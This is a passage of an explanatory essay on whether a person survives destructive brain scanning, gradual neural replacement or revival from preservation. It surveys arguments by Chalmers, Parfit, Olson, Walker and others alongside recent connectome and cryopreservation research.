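# Whether a person survives a destructive brain scan or later revival, and what belief in survival would mean for the law of death

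## What a destructive scan would do, and what surviving it would mean

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from a living brain to a computer. In the form many people expect first, technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices, image every slice, and use the images to build a computer model that works as the brain did. The slicing would destroy the brain. Someone would then wake up in a robot body or a virtual world, remembering the person's childhood and answering to the person's name. Philosophers disagree about whether this would be the same person or a new one with a dead person's memories.

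The disagreement matters in practice because the law of homicide, inheritance and life insurance treats death as final. If people came to believe that a stored scan could bring back the victim of a car crash, they would have reason to ask whether the driver had killed anyone.

### The procedures

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers sorts possible methods of uploading by what happens to the original brain and how quickly the change occurs. Arguments about survival often depend on these details.

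Destructive uploading would extend work that laboratories already do on small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Researchers first use chemicals to fix the brain's structure, then extract the brain and cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes image each section in enough detail to show single synapses, the junctions between neurons. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron across them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram.

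To simulate a brain from its wiring diagram, modellers still have to work out how strongly each synapse acts and how each neuron responds. Electron microscopy captures little of the molecular detail that determines these values, so the procedure in the report begins before death, with recordings of the living brain's activity.

The goal of the scan is an emulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish from a simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation must do so by reproducing the brain's internal causes and effects, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. An upload, in the sense that matters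 for survival, is the being that results from an emulation.

The teletransporter is an older thought experiment, which Derek Parfit made famous in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A machine on Earth puts a traveller to sleep, records the position of every atom in the body and destroys the body. The record travels at the speed of light to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica from local matter. The replica wakes up remembering the booth on Earth. It has a biological brain, so even someone who doubts that a computer could be conscious can ask whether the traveller survived.

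Gradual uploading has no single moment of destruction. Chalmers describes tiny devices that enter the brain and each attach to one neuron. A device learns to imitate its neuron, replaces it, and moves on to the next, until no original neurons remain. The person could stay awake throughout.

Nondestructive uploading would make the same kind of model and leave the brain unharmed. It would need a scanner that records every synapse from outside the skull, and Chalmers saw no near prospect of one. That has not changed much. The non-invasive methods that Zanichelli and colleagues discuss, such as functional MRI, cannot pick out individual neurons.

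Two further procedures start from preservation, the storage of a brain or body by cold, chemical fixation or both. Future doctors might repair the preserved brain and restart it, which Chalmers compares to waking a patient from a long coma. Or they might scan it and run an emulation, without ever restarting the brain itself. Either procedure could be used on the same brain, and Chalmers points out that people who sign up for preservation may want to leave instructions about which they would accept.

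Restoration from a backup differs from all of these in its timing. The person has a scan, lives on, and perhaps dies in an accident four years later. Somebody then runs the stored record. The restored person would remember the scan appointment but nothing from the four years after it. This kind of backup requires a nondestructive scan, unless the person is already an upload and can be backed up by copying a file. Backups for biological people are therefore probably further off than destructive uploading.

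Chalmers also considers rebuilding a dead person from video, writings and the testimony of friends, and thinks a superintelligent AI might come surprisingly close. The diary example gives some reason to doubt this, because a person's writings hold far less information than the brain that produced them.

| Procedure | The original matter | Experience | Could two people result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive uploading | The scan destroys it | Stops before the slicing; starts again in the upload, if anywhere | Yes, if someone runs the emulation twice |
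| Teletransporter | The machine destroys it | Stops during the transfer | Yes, if the machine spares the original or builds two replicas |
| Gradual uploading | Devices replace it bit by bit | Can carry on throughout | Not during the process, though the finished upload could be copied |
| Nondestructive uploading | Stays intact | Carries on in the original | Yes, in every case |
| Repair and reawakening of a preserved brain | Mostly remains, with repairs | Stops for the whole period of storage | Only if someone also emulates the brain |
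| Emulation of a preserved brain | Remains in storage, or perishes in the scan | Stops for the whole period of storage | Yes, if someone runs it twice or later reawakens the brain |
| Restoration from a backup | Lives on after the scan and perishes at death | Ends at death; the restored person picks up from the scan date | Yes, if someone uses the backup early or more than once |

Most rows allow for two people, a possibility that philosophers call branching and that causes much of the trouble in later arguments.

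### Would it be conscious, and would it be me?

Chalmers notes that "Will I survive?" is two questions. One is whether the upload would be conscious, meaning that there would be something it is like to be it. The other is whether it would be the same person who was scanned. If the upload has no experience, arguably nobody has survived, but even a conscious upload might be somebody else.

Theorists of consciousness divide mainly into biological theorists, who hold that only living tissue can have experiences, and functionalists, who hold that anything with the right causal organisation can have them, whatever it is made of. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He imagines surgeons replacing a brain's neurons one by one with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The patient's behaviour never changes, but consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade slowly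 or stay. If it vanished suddenly, all of experience would depend on a single neuron, or something smaller. If it faded, the patient would at some stage see in black and white, for example, but still sincerely describe colours. They would be badly wrong about their own experience while functioning normally in every other way. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness stays to the end.

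The argument rests on his stated assumption that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. It may also be less persuasive to a determined biological theorist than to an undecided reader. Someone who already thinks the finished silicon brain would describe colours it does not see has accepted the most extreme form of the odd result, and may accept a milder form halfway through the replacement.

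Even if the upload is conscious, it may not be the same person as the one who was scanned. Identical twins could match in every measurable feature and still be two people. Philosophers call such twins qualitatively identical (exactly alike) but not numerically identical (one and the same thing). Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. He would survive the twin's death, but if someone killed Chalmers, he would die, and the twin's survival would be at most a consolation.

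So the reasoning that an upload would be conscious cannot also show that it would be the original. If Chalmers is right, consciousness depends only on how a system is organised, but being a particular person depends on something more, since he and the twin are organised the same way and are two people. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), which defends the view that simulated minds can be conscious, also separates the two questions. It treats two machines that realise the same mental structure as two instances of it, and holds that puzzles about branching do not count against the consciousness of either.

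Asking the upload would not settle whether the person had survived. It would remember the person's life and sincerely say "it's me, it worked", but a molecular twin assembled last night would say the same.

### What "continuous" can mean

Few philosophers think exact likeness is enough for survival, and hardly anyone requires the same atoms, since living bodies replace theirs all the time. Most look for some continuity between the earlier person and the later one. "Continuity" can mean at least three things, and people on opposite sides of this debate use the word without saying which they mean.

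Continuity can mean an unbroken stream of consciousness. Chalmers gives this kind of continuity great weight, which is a large part of why he regards gradual uploading as the safest method.

Continuity can mean an unbroken causal process, in which the brain, or whatever is replacing it, keeps working and each state directly produces the next. The person never exists only as a stored record. A pessimist about sudden uploading can appeal to this kind of continuity. Chalmers describes a view on which the half-replaced brains in gradual uploading carry identity from one stage to the next, so a procedure that skips them loses the person.

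Survival can also mean overlapping memory and character, which philosophers call psychological continuity. In this sense, the person survives as an upload that remembers their past, carries out their plans and has their temper.

Experience, brain activity and the brain structure that holds memory usually continue together, but some can stop or be lost while others remain. General anaesthesia interrupts experience while the brain goes on working, and patients do not usually worry that someone else will wake up. Severe amnesia destroys much of a person's memory while experience and brain activity continue. Deep cold stops both experience and brain activity but may leave the structure intact.

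Gradual uploading could preserve all three kinds of continuity: memory and character, experience, and physical process. The teletransporter and destructive uploading preserve only memory and character. Reawakening a preserved brain breaks the continuity of experience and halts the process, though the organ endures. Defenders of this procedure have to decide whether a process that stops and restarts in the same organ counts as broken. A backup preserves memory and character only up to the date of the scan. Someone who calls a procedure safe because it "preserves continuity" needs to specify which kind.

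### What exists now

Nobody has uploaded a human being or revived one from preservation, but brain mapping has advanced quickly from a very small base.

When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2025, laboratories had complete connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly. For the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece was also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (*A connectomics milestone*) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which set a new record with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A checked map of a whole larval zebrafish brain is forthcoming. The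 human brain has 86 billion neurons, and Januszewski and Jain write that mapping it is not yet possible.

Reconstructing a whole human brain is still far too expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, down from about $16,500 in the original worm project. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the total could be higher because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images alone would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

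It is also unclear which details a scan would have to record for a faithful emulation, and scanning the brain alone may not be enough. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of a fly's entire nervous system, published in June 2026. According to the map, much of the control of behaviour lies in local circuits spread through the body.

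Simulating a brain from a map is harder than making the map. The best-known attempt is a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with more than 127,000 highly simplified neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, it got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a virtual fly body. Its chief executive, Andregg (2026), went much further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claiming both an upload and "91% behavior accuracy".

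Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain model sends signals through a small set of neurons that select actions such as "turn" or "groom", and controllers trained beforehand move the legs. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) would have produced much the same video.

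In *The digital sphinx*, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, attached a simulated worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained the combination until it walked. If a worm's connectome can drive a virtual fly, then a walking virtual fly is poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. Shiu himself told The Transmitter, for *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

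The word "upload" caused the offence. As the LessWrong essay observes, to call a fly uploaded rather than simulated is to claim that the thing in the computer is in some sense that fly, not just similar to it. Eon Systems reported no test of whether its model kept anything a particular fly had learned, so the demonstration has no bearing on survival under any of the theories discussed here.

Judging by their announcements, larger projects do not aim to copy one person's mind in this sense either. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a planned "digital twin" of the human brain, which would be a model trained on data that scientists expect to spend five years collecting.

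German, Akdas and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, cooled mouse brain tissue into a glass-like state without ice, both as slices and as a whole brain inside the skull, and then rewarmed it. The hippocampus, a region important for memory, recovered for a short time. According to FAU's *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again* (2026), the university's own account, the slices were cooled to −130 °C and electrical signals restarted spontaneously after rewarming. Activity had stopped completely while the tissue was in the glass-like state, so its return counts against the objection that adult brain tissue is too fragile to preserve in this way.

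This result is still far from reviving an animal. A slice absorbs protective chemicals from every side, but an intact brain has to receive them through its blood vessels, and uneven warming can crack the tissue. In BBC Science Focus' *We’re closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*, Alexander German, the study's lead author, said the work was "not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis".

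## The case that the person survives

The usual case for survival starts from a psychological view of persons. On this view, people survive as long as their memories, intentions, beliefs and character do, and a brain matters only because it carries these things. If a machine could carry them too, the person could survive in the machine. Defenders of this case must define psychological continuity in a way that a scan could satisfy, and give a reason to think that an upload would have a mind.

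### From Locke to Parfit

John Locke published the view's best-known example in 1694. According to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* (2019), it appears in a chapter he added to the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* after William Molyneux encouraged him. In the example, the soul of a prince, with all its memories of a princely life, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. *Locke's psychological theory of personal identity* quotes the passage, in which Locke says everyone can see that the result is the same person as the prince, "accountable only for the Prince's actions". Nobody, he adds, would call him the same man, by which Locke meant the same human being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up Locke's position as the view that a person goes where their consciousness goes.

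In Locke's example, the prince's soul moves with him, and no scanner could record a soul. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, rebuilt Locke's view without the soul and repaired its worst fault. Locke had claimed that nobody can have committed a crime unless they now remember committing it, which would make it impossible to forget anything one has done. Parfit's counterexample was that he could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, although he had certainly done so.

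Parfit's repair begins with direct psychological connections. Such a connection holds when somebody remembers an experience from the day before, carries out an earlier intention, or keeps a belief, a desire or any other psychological feature. A person today may have several thousand of these connections to a person yesterday, or only one. Parfit calls the link strong if the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. He concedes that no exact threshold would be plausible, and he does not say how to count the connections.

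Strong connectedness cannot be identity, because identity is transitive (if A is B, and B is C, then A is C) and strong connectedness is not. Parfit was strongly connected to himself the day before, who was strongly connected to himself the day before that, and so on back, yet he had few memories from twenty years earlier. So he defines psychological continuity as overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Suppose that in nearly everyone's life at least 1,000 connections join one day to the next, so that 500 make a strong link. A woman of fifty might have only 80 connections with herself at thirty, but she is still continuous with that younger woman because a chain of about 7,300 overnight links runs between them and every link is strong.

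Under this definition, a person could survive a fairly imperfect scan. On the same invented numbers, an upload that kept 600 connections would qualify. Those connections need not include memories, since Parfit thinks a believer in psychological continuity can accept that a person survives complete amnesia if enough else continues. He says he would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character. By that standard, a scan that captured every memory but got the person's temperament badly wrong might be a worse failure than one that lost a decade of memories.

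Under Parfit's full criterion, a person today is the same as some past person if and only if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no different person is also continuous with the past one. The last condition addresses copies, which are the source of the main objection to the whole view. Parfit adds that being the same person consists in nothing beyond such facts. He also points out that materialists can accept this, since someone can believe that every mental event is a physical event in a brain and still think that a person could move to a new brain.

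### The right kind of cause

Whether anyone survives the teletransporter depends on the condition about causes. Parfit explains this condition with a climbing accident. A climber's companion shouts something just before the climber falls and is knocked unconscious, and afterwards the companion tells him what the shout was. Years later the climber seems to remember hearing it. He did hear it, but he isn't remembering it, because his apparent memory comes from the companion's account.

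Parfit's Narrow version of the psychological criterion requires the normal cause. The normal cause of a memory includes the continued existence of the brain that had the experience, so in most cases the Narrow version gives the same answers as a view that requires the same brain. On the Narrow version, the traveller dies in the teletransporter, because the replica's memories come from a recording, a radio signal and a machine on Mars.

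The Wide version allows any reliable cause. Parfit's machine is unusual but reliable, so the replica is the traveller. The Widest version allows any cause, so it gives the same verdict. The two versions would give different verdicts on an unreliable machine. If a scanner scrambled nine passengers in ten and copied the tenth perfectly by luck, the tenth would survive on the Widest version, but arguably not on the Wide one. The first attempts at uploading might be more like this scanner than like Parfit's machine.

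The case for survival then depends heavily on why an abnormal cause of psychological continuity should be good enough. Parfit offers what he calls a partial analogy, in which artificial eyes send the optic nerve the same electrical patterns as natural ones. Someone who had gone blind would again have visual experiences that matched what was in front of them and depended reliably on the light coming from it. Parfit argues that even if a purist refused to call this seeing, it would be just as good, both as a way of knowing what is there and as a source of pleasure. He thinks a believer in psychological continuity can make a similar claim about continuity with an abnormal cause.

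The analogy shows that insisting on normal causes can be mere pedantry, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the person survives. Nobody doubts that the patient who receives the artificial eyes is the patient who went blind, so the new arrangement can be just as good for that patient. In the teletransporter case, the two sides disagree about whether the original person still exists. Also, "just as good as survival" is a different claim from "survival", a distinction Parfit himself later uses when he argues that identity is not what matters.

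### Would a functional copy be conscious?

Unlike Parfit's replica, an upload does not have an ordinary brain made of cells. If it has no experiences, a believer in psychological continuity has very little basis for saying the person survives. The main argument that it would have experiences is the fading-qualia argument, which involves replacing neurons with silicon. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers (1995) gives the full argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*.

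The argument concerns functional copies. A system's functional organisation, in Chalmers's sense, consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on outside input. A silicon system is a functional copy of a brain if its parts depend on one another in the same way, in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do.

Suppose that such a copy, which Chalmers calls Robot, feels nothing. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with shouting fans, bright red and yellow uniforms and a throbbing headache, while chips gradually replace his neurons until the result is Robot. Since Chalmers has vivid experiences and Robot by assumption has none, experience must disappear at some point during the replacement.

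If consciousness disappeared suddenly as neurons were replaced one by one, swapping a single neuron back and forth could switch a whole field of experience on and off. Chalmers thinks this would require a jump in the laws of nature unlike any found elsewhere.

Or the experience might fade gradually. Joe, a system halfway between Chalmers and Robot, sees a tepid pink where Chalmers saw bright red, hears a distant rumble instead of the crowd, and has only a very mild headache. But Joe works exactly as Chalmers did, so he exclaims at the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. He is thoughtful and rational but wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers admits that this is logically possible but finds it much less plausible than the remaining option, that nothing fades and Robot is conscious.

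John Searle, who thought the biology of the brain was essential to consciousness, imagined the patient's situation differently. In his version, the patient notices that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say "I see a red object in front of me". Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could support the patient's horror. He argues that the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, when they supported thoughts about basketball, and that Searle would be unlikely to accept that the chips support the new thought.

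A harder objection is that some blind patients sincerely insist that they can see, so people can be massively wrong about their own experience. Chalmers says that these patients have damaged reasoning and Joe does not. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Ned Block's objection that this begs the question. If Joe's experience has faded, his introspection is failing badly, and he counts as undamaged only if "undamaged" means "organised like the original".

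Mogensen's own reply lets the biological theorist deny that Joe's experience fades. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity spread across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether it still counts as *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze, but it is never a bronze of anybody else. Likewise, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has the full, vivid experience, but he never has a pale pink one. So nobody who is definitely conscious is ever wrong about what they feel.

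This reply needs two controversial assumptions. The first is that consciousness allows borderline cases. Chalmers and many others find such cases hard to make sense of, though Mogensen observes that life evolved gradually and that a sharp first moment of consciousness is also hard to believe in. The second is that experience comes as a whole, with no part conscious on its own. Otherwise surgeons could replace all the visual neurons first and produce someone who hears normally, sees nothing and fails to notice. Chalmers accepts a holism of this kind, so the reply is especially awkward for him. But it also has the awkward consequence that, halfway through the operation, there would be no fact about whether anyone had a headache.

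Mogensen has shown that a biological theorist can resist the argument without believing in Joe, but that doesn't make the biological theory true. Someone not already committed to neurons may still find it simpler to suppose that the headache continues.

Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only real functional copies, and matching a brain's outputs is not enough to make one. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* illustrates this with a toy system of two linked on-off variables, each helping to set the other's next value. A table listing the correct output for every possible history of inputs would behave identically from outside. But if an experimenter changes one of the toy system's variables, its later behaviour changes in a predictable way, and the table has no such variable to change. A file that merely stores a connectome also fails because nothing in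 it is running, so on this account a backup on a disk would not be conscious, whatever might be true once somebody ran it.

### One per cent a month

A conscious upload might still be someone else. To argue that it would be the original person, Chalmers uses gradual replacement again, this time to track identity. A man called Dave has 1% of his brain replaced by a silicon circuit that does the same job. A month later he has another 1% replaced, and after 100 months, a little over eight years, no original brain is left. Assume that he has been conscious throughout. The argument then runs:

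1. After each month's replacement, the resulting person is the same person as the one who existed just before it.
2. If that is true of all 100 replacements, the person at the end is the same person as the original Dave.
3. So the person at the end is Dave.

Premise 2 just applies the transitivity of identity a hundred times. To reject premise 1, a critic has to say that some particular 1% makes the difference between Dave and a stranger. If Chalmers shrinks the steps until each replaces a single neuron, the critic has to say that losing one neuron can end a person's life. On that view, ordinary people might be dying unnoticed, since neurons die every day.

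Next Chalmers speeds the process up. If Dave survives over years, it is hard to see why he should not survive over hours, with the devices replacing his neurons one at a time while he stays awake. For this version Chalmers adds support from the stream of consciousness. Replacing one neuron, or a few, does not interrupt experience from one moment to the next. If there is no interruption at any moment, experience is continuous from start to finish. In that case there is one stream, and if there is one stream, he argues, the original person has survived. Hours then become minutes, minutes become seconds, and the limit is the replacement of the whole brain at once:

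4. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
5. So Dave survives instant uploading.

With 86 billion neurons in the brain, the 100-month schedule replaces about 330 a second. An eight-hour schedule replaces about three million a second, which is still only 0.0035% of the brain. A one-minute schedule replaces 1.7% of the brain every second, more than the 100-month schedule replaces in a month. Chalmers grants that the case for unbroken experience becomes less secure at around the scale of seconds, but he still finds it hard to see why a person would survive replacement over minutes but not over seconds.

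The obvious objection is that this is a slippery-slope argument. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but anyone who repeats that step often enough will end up calling a single grain a heap. Chalmers rejects the same objection to the fading-qualia argument, because there he allows that experience might fade by degrees and gives a separate reason for thinking the intermediate cases impossible. That defence does not apply to Dave's case. Premises 1 and 2 have exactly the form of the heap argument, and Chalmers acknowledges that a critic can say so. The critic might hold that survival comes in degrees, so that each month's Dave survives almost completely as the next month's Dave but less and less as the later ones. On that view, the operation kills him slowly.

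Gradually replacing Dave's neurons can slowly kill him only if he is losing something that matters to survival. On the psychological view he isn't, because in month 100 he remembers his childhood as well as he would have with his old neurons. If living brain tissue is what matters, he is losing exactly 1% of it a month. So the argument probably can't persuade a reader who already believes that the tissue is the person. But that reader still has to describe Dave's condition in month 50, when he goes to work and recognises his children but is supposedly half gone.

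Chalmers also answers the slow-killing view by pointing out that the matter in an ordinary brain changes over the years, so if gradual replacement kills Dave, it may be killing everybody. Parfit describes a wooden ship that its owners repair in harbour until, after fifty years, none of the original timber is left. He considers it the same ship, and notes that the human body similarly replaces most of its cells several times in a lifetime.

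The reply is decisive against anyone who thinks a person needs the same atoms, though perhaps nobody thinks this. It is less effective against a biological view. Parfit makes an exception for some brain cells, so the comparison has to rest partly on the changing matter inside cells that persist. Ordinary replacement also exchanges living material for other living material, within something that remains an organism throughout, whereas Dave's devices replace living material with silicon. A biological theorist could accept the first kind of replacement and still object to the second, and it would take a further argument, such as the one about Joe, to change their mind.

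Even if the argument works, people are likely to face a slightly different procedure before instant uploading. In the limiting case, Dave's new brain takes over the instant the old one is gone. In destructive uploading, technicians fix and slice the brain, and the emulation starts after a delay that could last years. A defender could build another series, with a gap of a second, then a minute, then a decade, and ask at what point the person is lost. The heap objection would apply again, and so would the reply that people survive long comas, though a comatose patient still has the original brain.

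Chalmers expects that if gradual uploading ever happens, most people will come to see it as survival, because their uploaded friends will report that everything seems the same. He may well be right about what people would believe, though a newly made molecular twin would give the same report.

His own confidence falls as the process gets faster. He is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival and would happily choose it, though he admits that it may not be available in his lifetime. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate to undergo it. He thinks that a pessimist's best reply is to reject premise 4, arguing that the half-replaced brains preserve identity and an instant swap skips them. He recognises that the possibility of copies supports an argument for the opposite conclusion, and that the two arguments cannot both be sound.

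## The case that the person dies

Suppose a scanner recorded Dave's brain without harming it. Dave would get up from the table, and an upload with his memories would wake in a computer. It is natural to think that Dave is still the man by the table, not the upload. If so, it is hard to see how destroying his brain could have turned the same upload into him. Other arguments that destructive uploading kills rest on views about what people are, what a scan can carry, and whether a computer can feel anything. These arguments are largely independent, so a defender of uploading has to answer all of them.

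### When the original gets up from the table

Chalmers calls the man by the table BioDave and the upload DigiDave. He finds it natural to say that BioDave has a right to Dave's possessions and friends and DigiDave does not, because BioDave is Dave. This suggests an argument for pessimists:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading.
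3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

Premise 2 is plausible because the two cases differ only in what has happened to a brain in another room. In both, technicians load the same data into the same machine, and DigiDave wakes with the same memories.

The philosopher Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, set out in 1981, contradicts premise 2. On this theory, a person survives as the later being most closely related to them, if the relation is close enough and no other being is equally close. BioDave has both Dave's memories and his body, so while BioDave exists, he is Dave. If the scan destroys the body, DigiDave is the closest being left, and Dave survives in the computer.

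A drawback is that DigiDave's identity then depends on somebody else, which Chalmers says some people will find "unacceptably extrinsic". DigiDave could not tell from anything about himself whether he was forty years old or a minute old. He would have to ask the clinic whether the slicing had gone ahead. Social statuses can depend on other people in this way. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies on another continent, though nothing in her has changed. But whether Dave will feel anything tomorrow does not seem to be a matter of social status.

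The problem is worse when two uploads are equally close to the original person. Suppose the scan destroys Dave's brain. On this view, he survives if one computer runs the emulation but not if two do, because neither upload is then closer to him than the other. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson asks how the second upload could destroy Dave when it has no effect on the first. One person cannot be two people, but Olson doubts that this logical fact alone could kill anybody.

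A plain ban on branching, like the one in Parfit's criterion, has the even stranger result that a harmless scan kills Dave. BioDave and DigiDave are both psychologically continuous with him, so neither is Dave. Olson points out that Martians could be secretly scanning his own brain and running the result. He would then cease to exist mid-sentence, and a new person with his memories would finish the sentence without anyone noticing. Closest-continuer theory avoids this by identifying Dave with the candidate who has his body. Olson finds that arbitrary too, because anyone who can survive destructive uploading can evidently survive without the body.

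Proponents of branching identity reject premise 1 instead and treat BioDave and DigiDave as equally good continuations of Dave. Wiley (2023) defends this view, which Cerullo and others proposed earlier, in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*. The obvious objection is that if both men are Dave, they must be the same person, though one may be eating lunch while the other explores a virtual beach. Wiley replies that personal identity is looser than mathematical identity and applies only backwards in time. On this view, BioDave and DigiDave were both Dave, much as two cells can come from the division of one, but it does not follow that BioDave is DigiDave.

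Wiley also attacks a popular reason for accepting premise 1, the thought that "you" would stay behind your own eyes while a copy woke up elsewhere. Using "you" this way already assumes that Dave remains in the old body. In neutral terms, one man reports that the procedure failed, another reports that it worked, and onlookers have decided to believe the first. The feeling of staying put does not settle which man is the original either. BioDave could wear a virtual-reality headset that suddenly shows him a new place, while DigiDave wakes in a room exactly like the scanning room. BioDave would then feel that he had moved and DigiDave would not, but that would not make DigiDave the original.

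Wiley seems to be right about "you", but someone could still accept premise 1 because BioDave has Dave's living brain. Branching identity also gives an unsatisfying answer to a patient about to be scanned. Wiley regards "Who will I become?" as essentially a nonsense question and suggests asking how future people will feel about having been the patient, but a frightened patient may feel that this changes the subject.

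Timing also matters on this view. Wiley advises anyone who dreads being the disappointed survivor to choose destructive uploading. But if the slicer starts an hour late, BioDave has had an hour of thoughts that DigiDave does not share. Wiley holds that the two become different people once their states diverge, so the slicer would apparently kill someone who does not survive as the upload.

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is a related one, that Dave survives as both men without being identical to either. This reply is modelled on Parfit's divided-brain case, and Chalmers admits that it raises uncomfortable questions about whether DigiDave has the same rights as BioDave.

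### Sending a person by telegraph

Olson thinks the puzzles about copies are symptoms of a deeper problem, since a *Star Trek* teleporter raises them without uploading anyone to a computer. In his view, uploading is impossible because people are material things. A material thing can replace all its matter over time, as living bodies do, but not all at once, and moving it requires moving at least some of its matter. Sending information about a shoe or a dog does not move it, and if Olson is right, the same is true of a person.

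He then asks what sort of material thing a person is. Someone who looks in a mirror sees an animal of exactly their own size, and Olson takes the person to be that animal. A scan may leave the animal unharmed, injure it or scatter its atoms, but it does not turn the animal into a computer. Nobody could truthfully say that the computer was once an embryo of a few dozen cells. Some philosophers think that each person is a brain, not a whole animal, but a scan does not turn a brain into a computer either.

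If a transfer of information could move Dave into a computer, then Dave has a property that no animal or brain has. He must therefore already be something other than an animal or a brain, even if he is never scanned. The same is true of everyone else, so anyone who believes in uploading needs to say what people are instead.

One suggestion is that an organism makes up a person as a lump of clay makes up a statue. A statue that gets a new arm comes to consist of different clay, and perhaps a person could likewise come to consist of part of a computer. Olson objects that this asserts that people can survive without material continuity but does not explain how, and that it leaves the puzzles about copies unsolved.

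He finds more promise in the view that people have parts in time as well as in space, so that Dave's childhood is a part of him just as his nose is. On the most generous version of this view, any collection of such parts makes up a thing. One such thing consists of Dave up to the scan and DigiDave afterwards, and it does pass from a body to a computer. If technicians make two uploads, there were two people all along, who shared all their parts up to the scan.

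But on this view there are far too many such things. One of them consists of Olson until midnight and some other human being from then on. If Olson were going to be shot at dawn, that thing's survival would not comfort him. So the parts of a single person must be more closely linked, and Olson suggests that the link must give the person a selfish reason to care about what happens later.

To test whether uploading provides that link, he imagines kidnappers who will scan him without harming him, run the upload, and then torture either the upload or the human being, whichever he chooses. Thinking only of himself, he would much rather they tortured the upload, and he suspects he would not care about it at all. If uploading preserved what matters to him, he should be indifferent to which one they tortured.

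The test uses a nondestructive scan, so it may show only that people care less about an upload while the original is still alive. Olson replies that he knows of no philosopher who thinks self-concern should depend on who else exists. That is a fair challenge to most defenders of uploading, though someone who accepts closest-continuer theory might be willing to say that it should. Olson is also not very confident of the result, and allows that he may be wrong about what is in his own interest.

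*Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011) gives two cases against tying personal identity to the body. In one, aliens tell you that within twelve hours a stroke will destroy many of your memories and damage your intelligence. They can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one body can survive. Most of the people Walker asked preferred the replica. He adds that the choice must be purely selfish and that you would rather live with the stroke than die, so the preference is hard to explain unless you expect to be the replica.

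In the other case, scientists discover that alien machines have vaporised and rebuilt every sleeping person every night to protect them from radiation. If people are their bodies, everyone alive is less than a day old. Walker thinks hardly anyone would draw this conclusion and so stop looking after "their" children or hand back their driving licence.

Neither case refutes Olson, and Walker does not claim that every opponent will be persuaded. People who choose the replica may be valuing what they would leave behind, even when told not to. A parent rebuilt last night would have good reason to make the children's breakfast even if they were not the person who put the children to bed. Still, the nightly case shows that the organism view is hard to accept, because its supporters would have to believe that a process nobody had ever noticed was killing the whole human race every night.

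### Novels, paintings and people

Olson's argument assumes that people are material. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, leaves that open and asks what sort of thing anyone can upload. As a child, he could not understand how his father's fax machine sent paper down a telephone line, or why the paper was still there afterwards. The machine was in fact sending only information, in the form of instructions for printing another sheet.

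Goldwater argues that a scan sends information, so uploading can move a mind only if the mind is information and not the thing that stores it. Information is abstract in the sense that it can be fully present in many places at once. If a mind can be uploaded, it could therefore have many instances, just as a book can have many copies.

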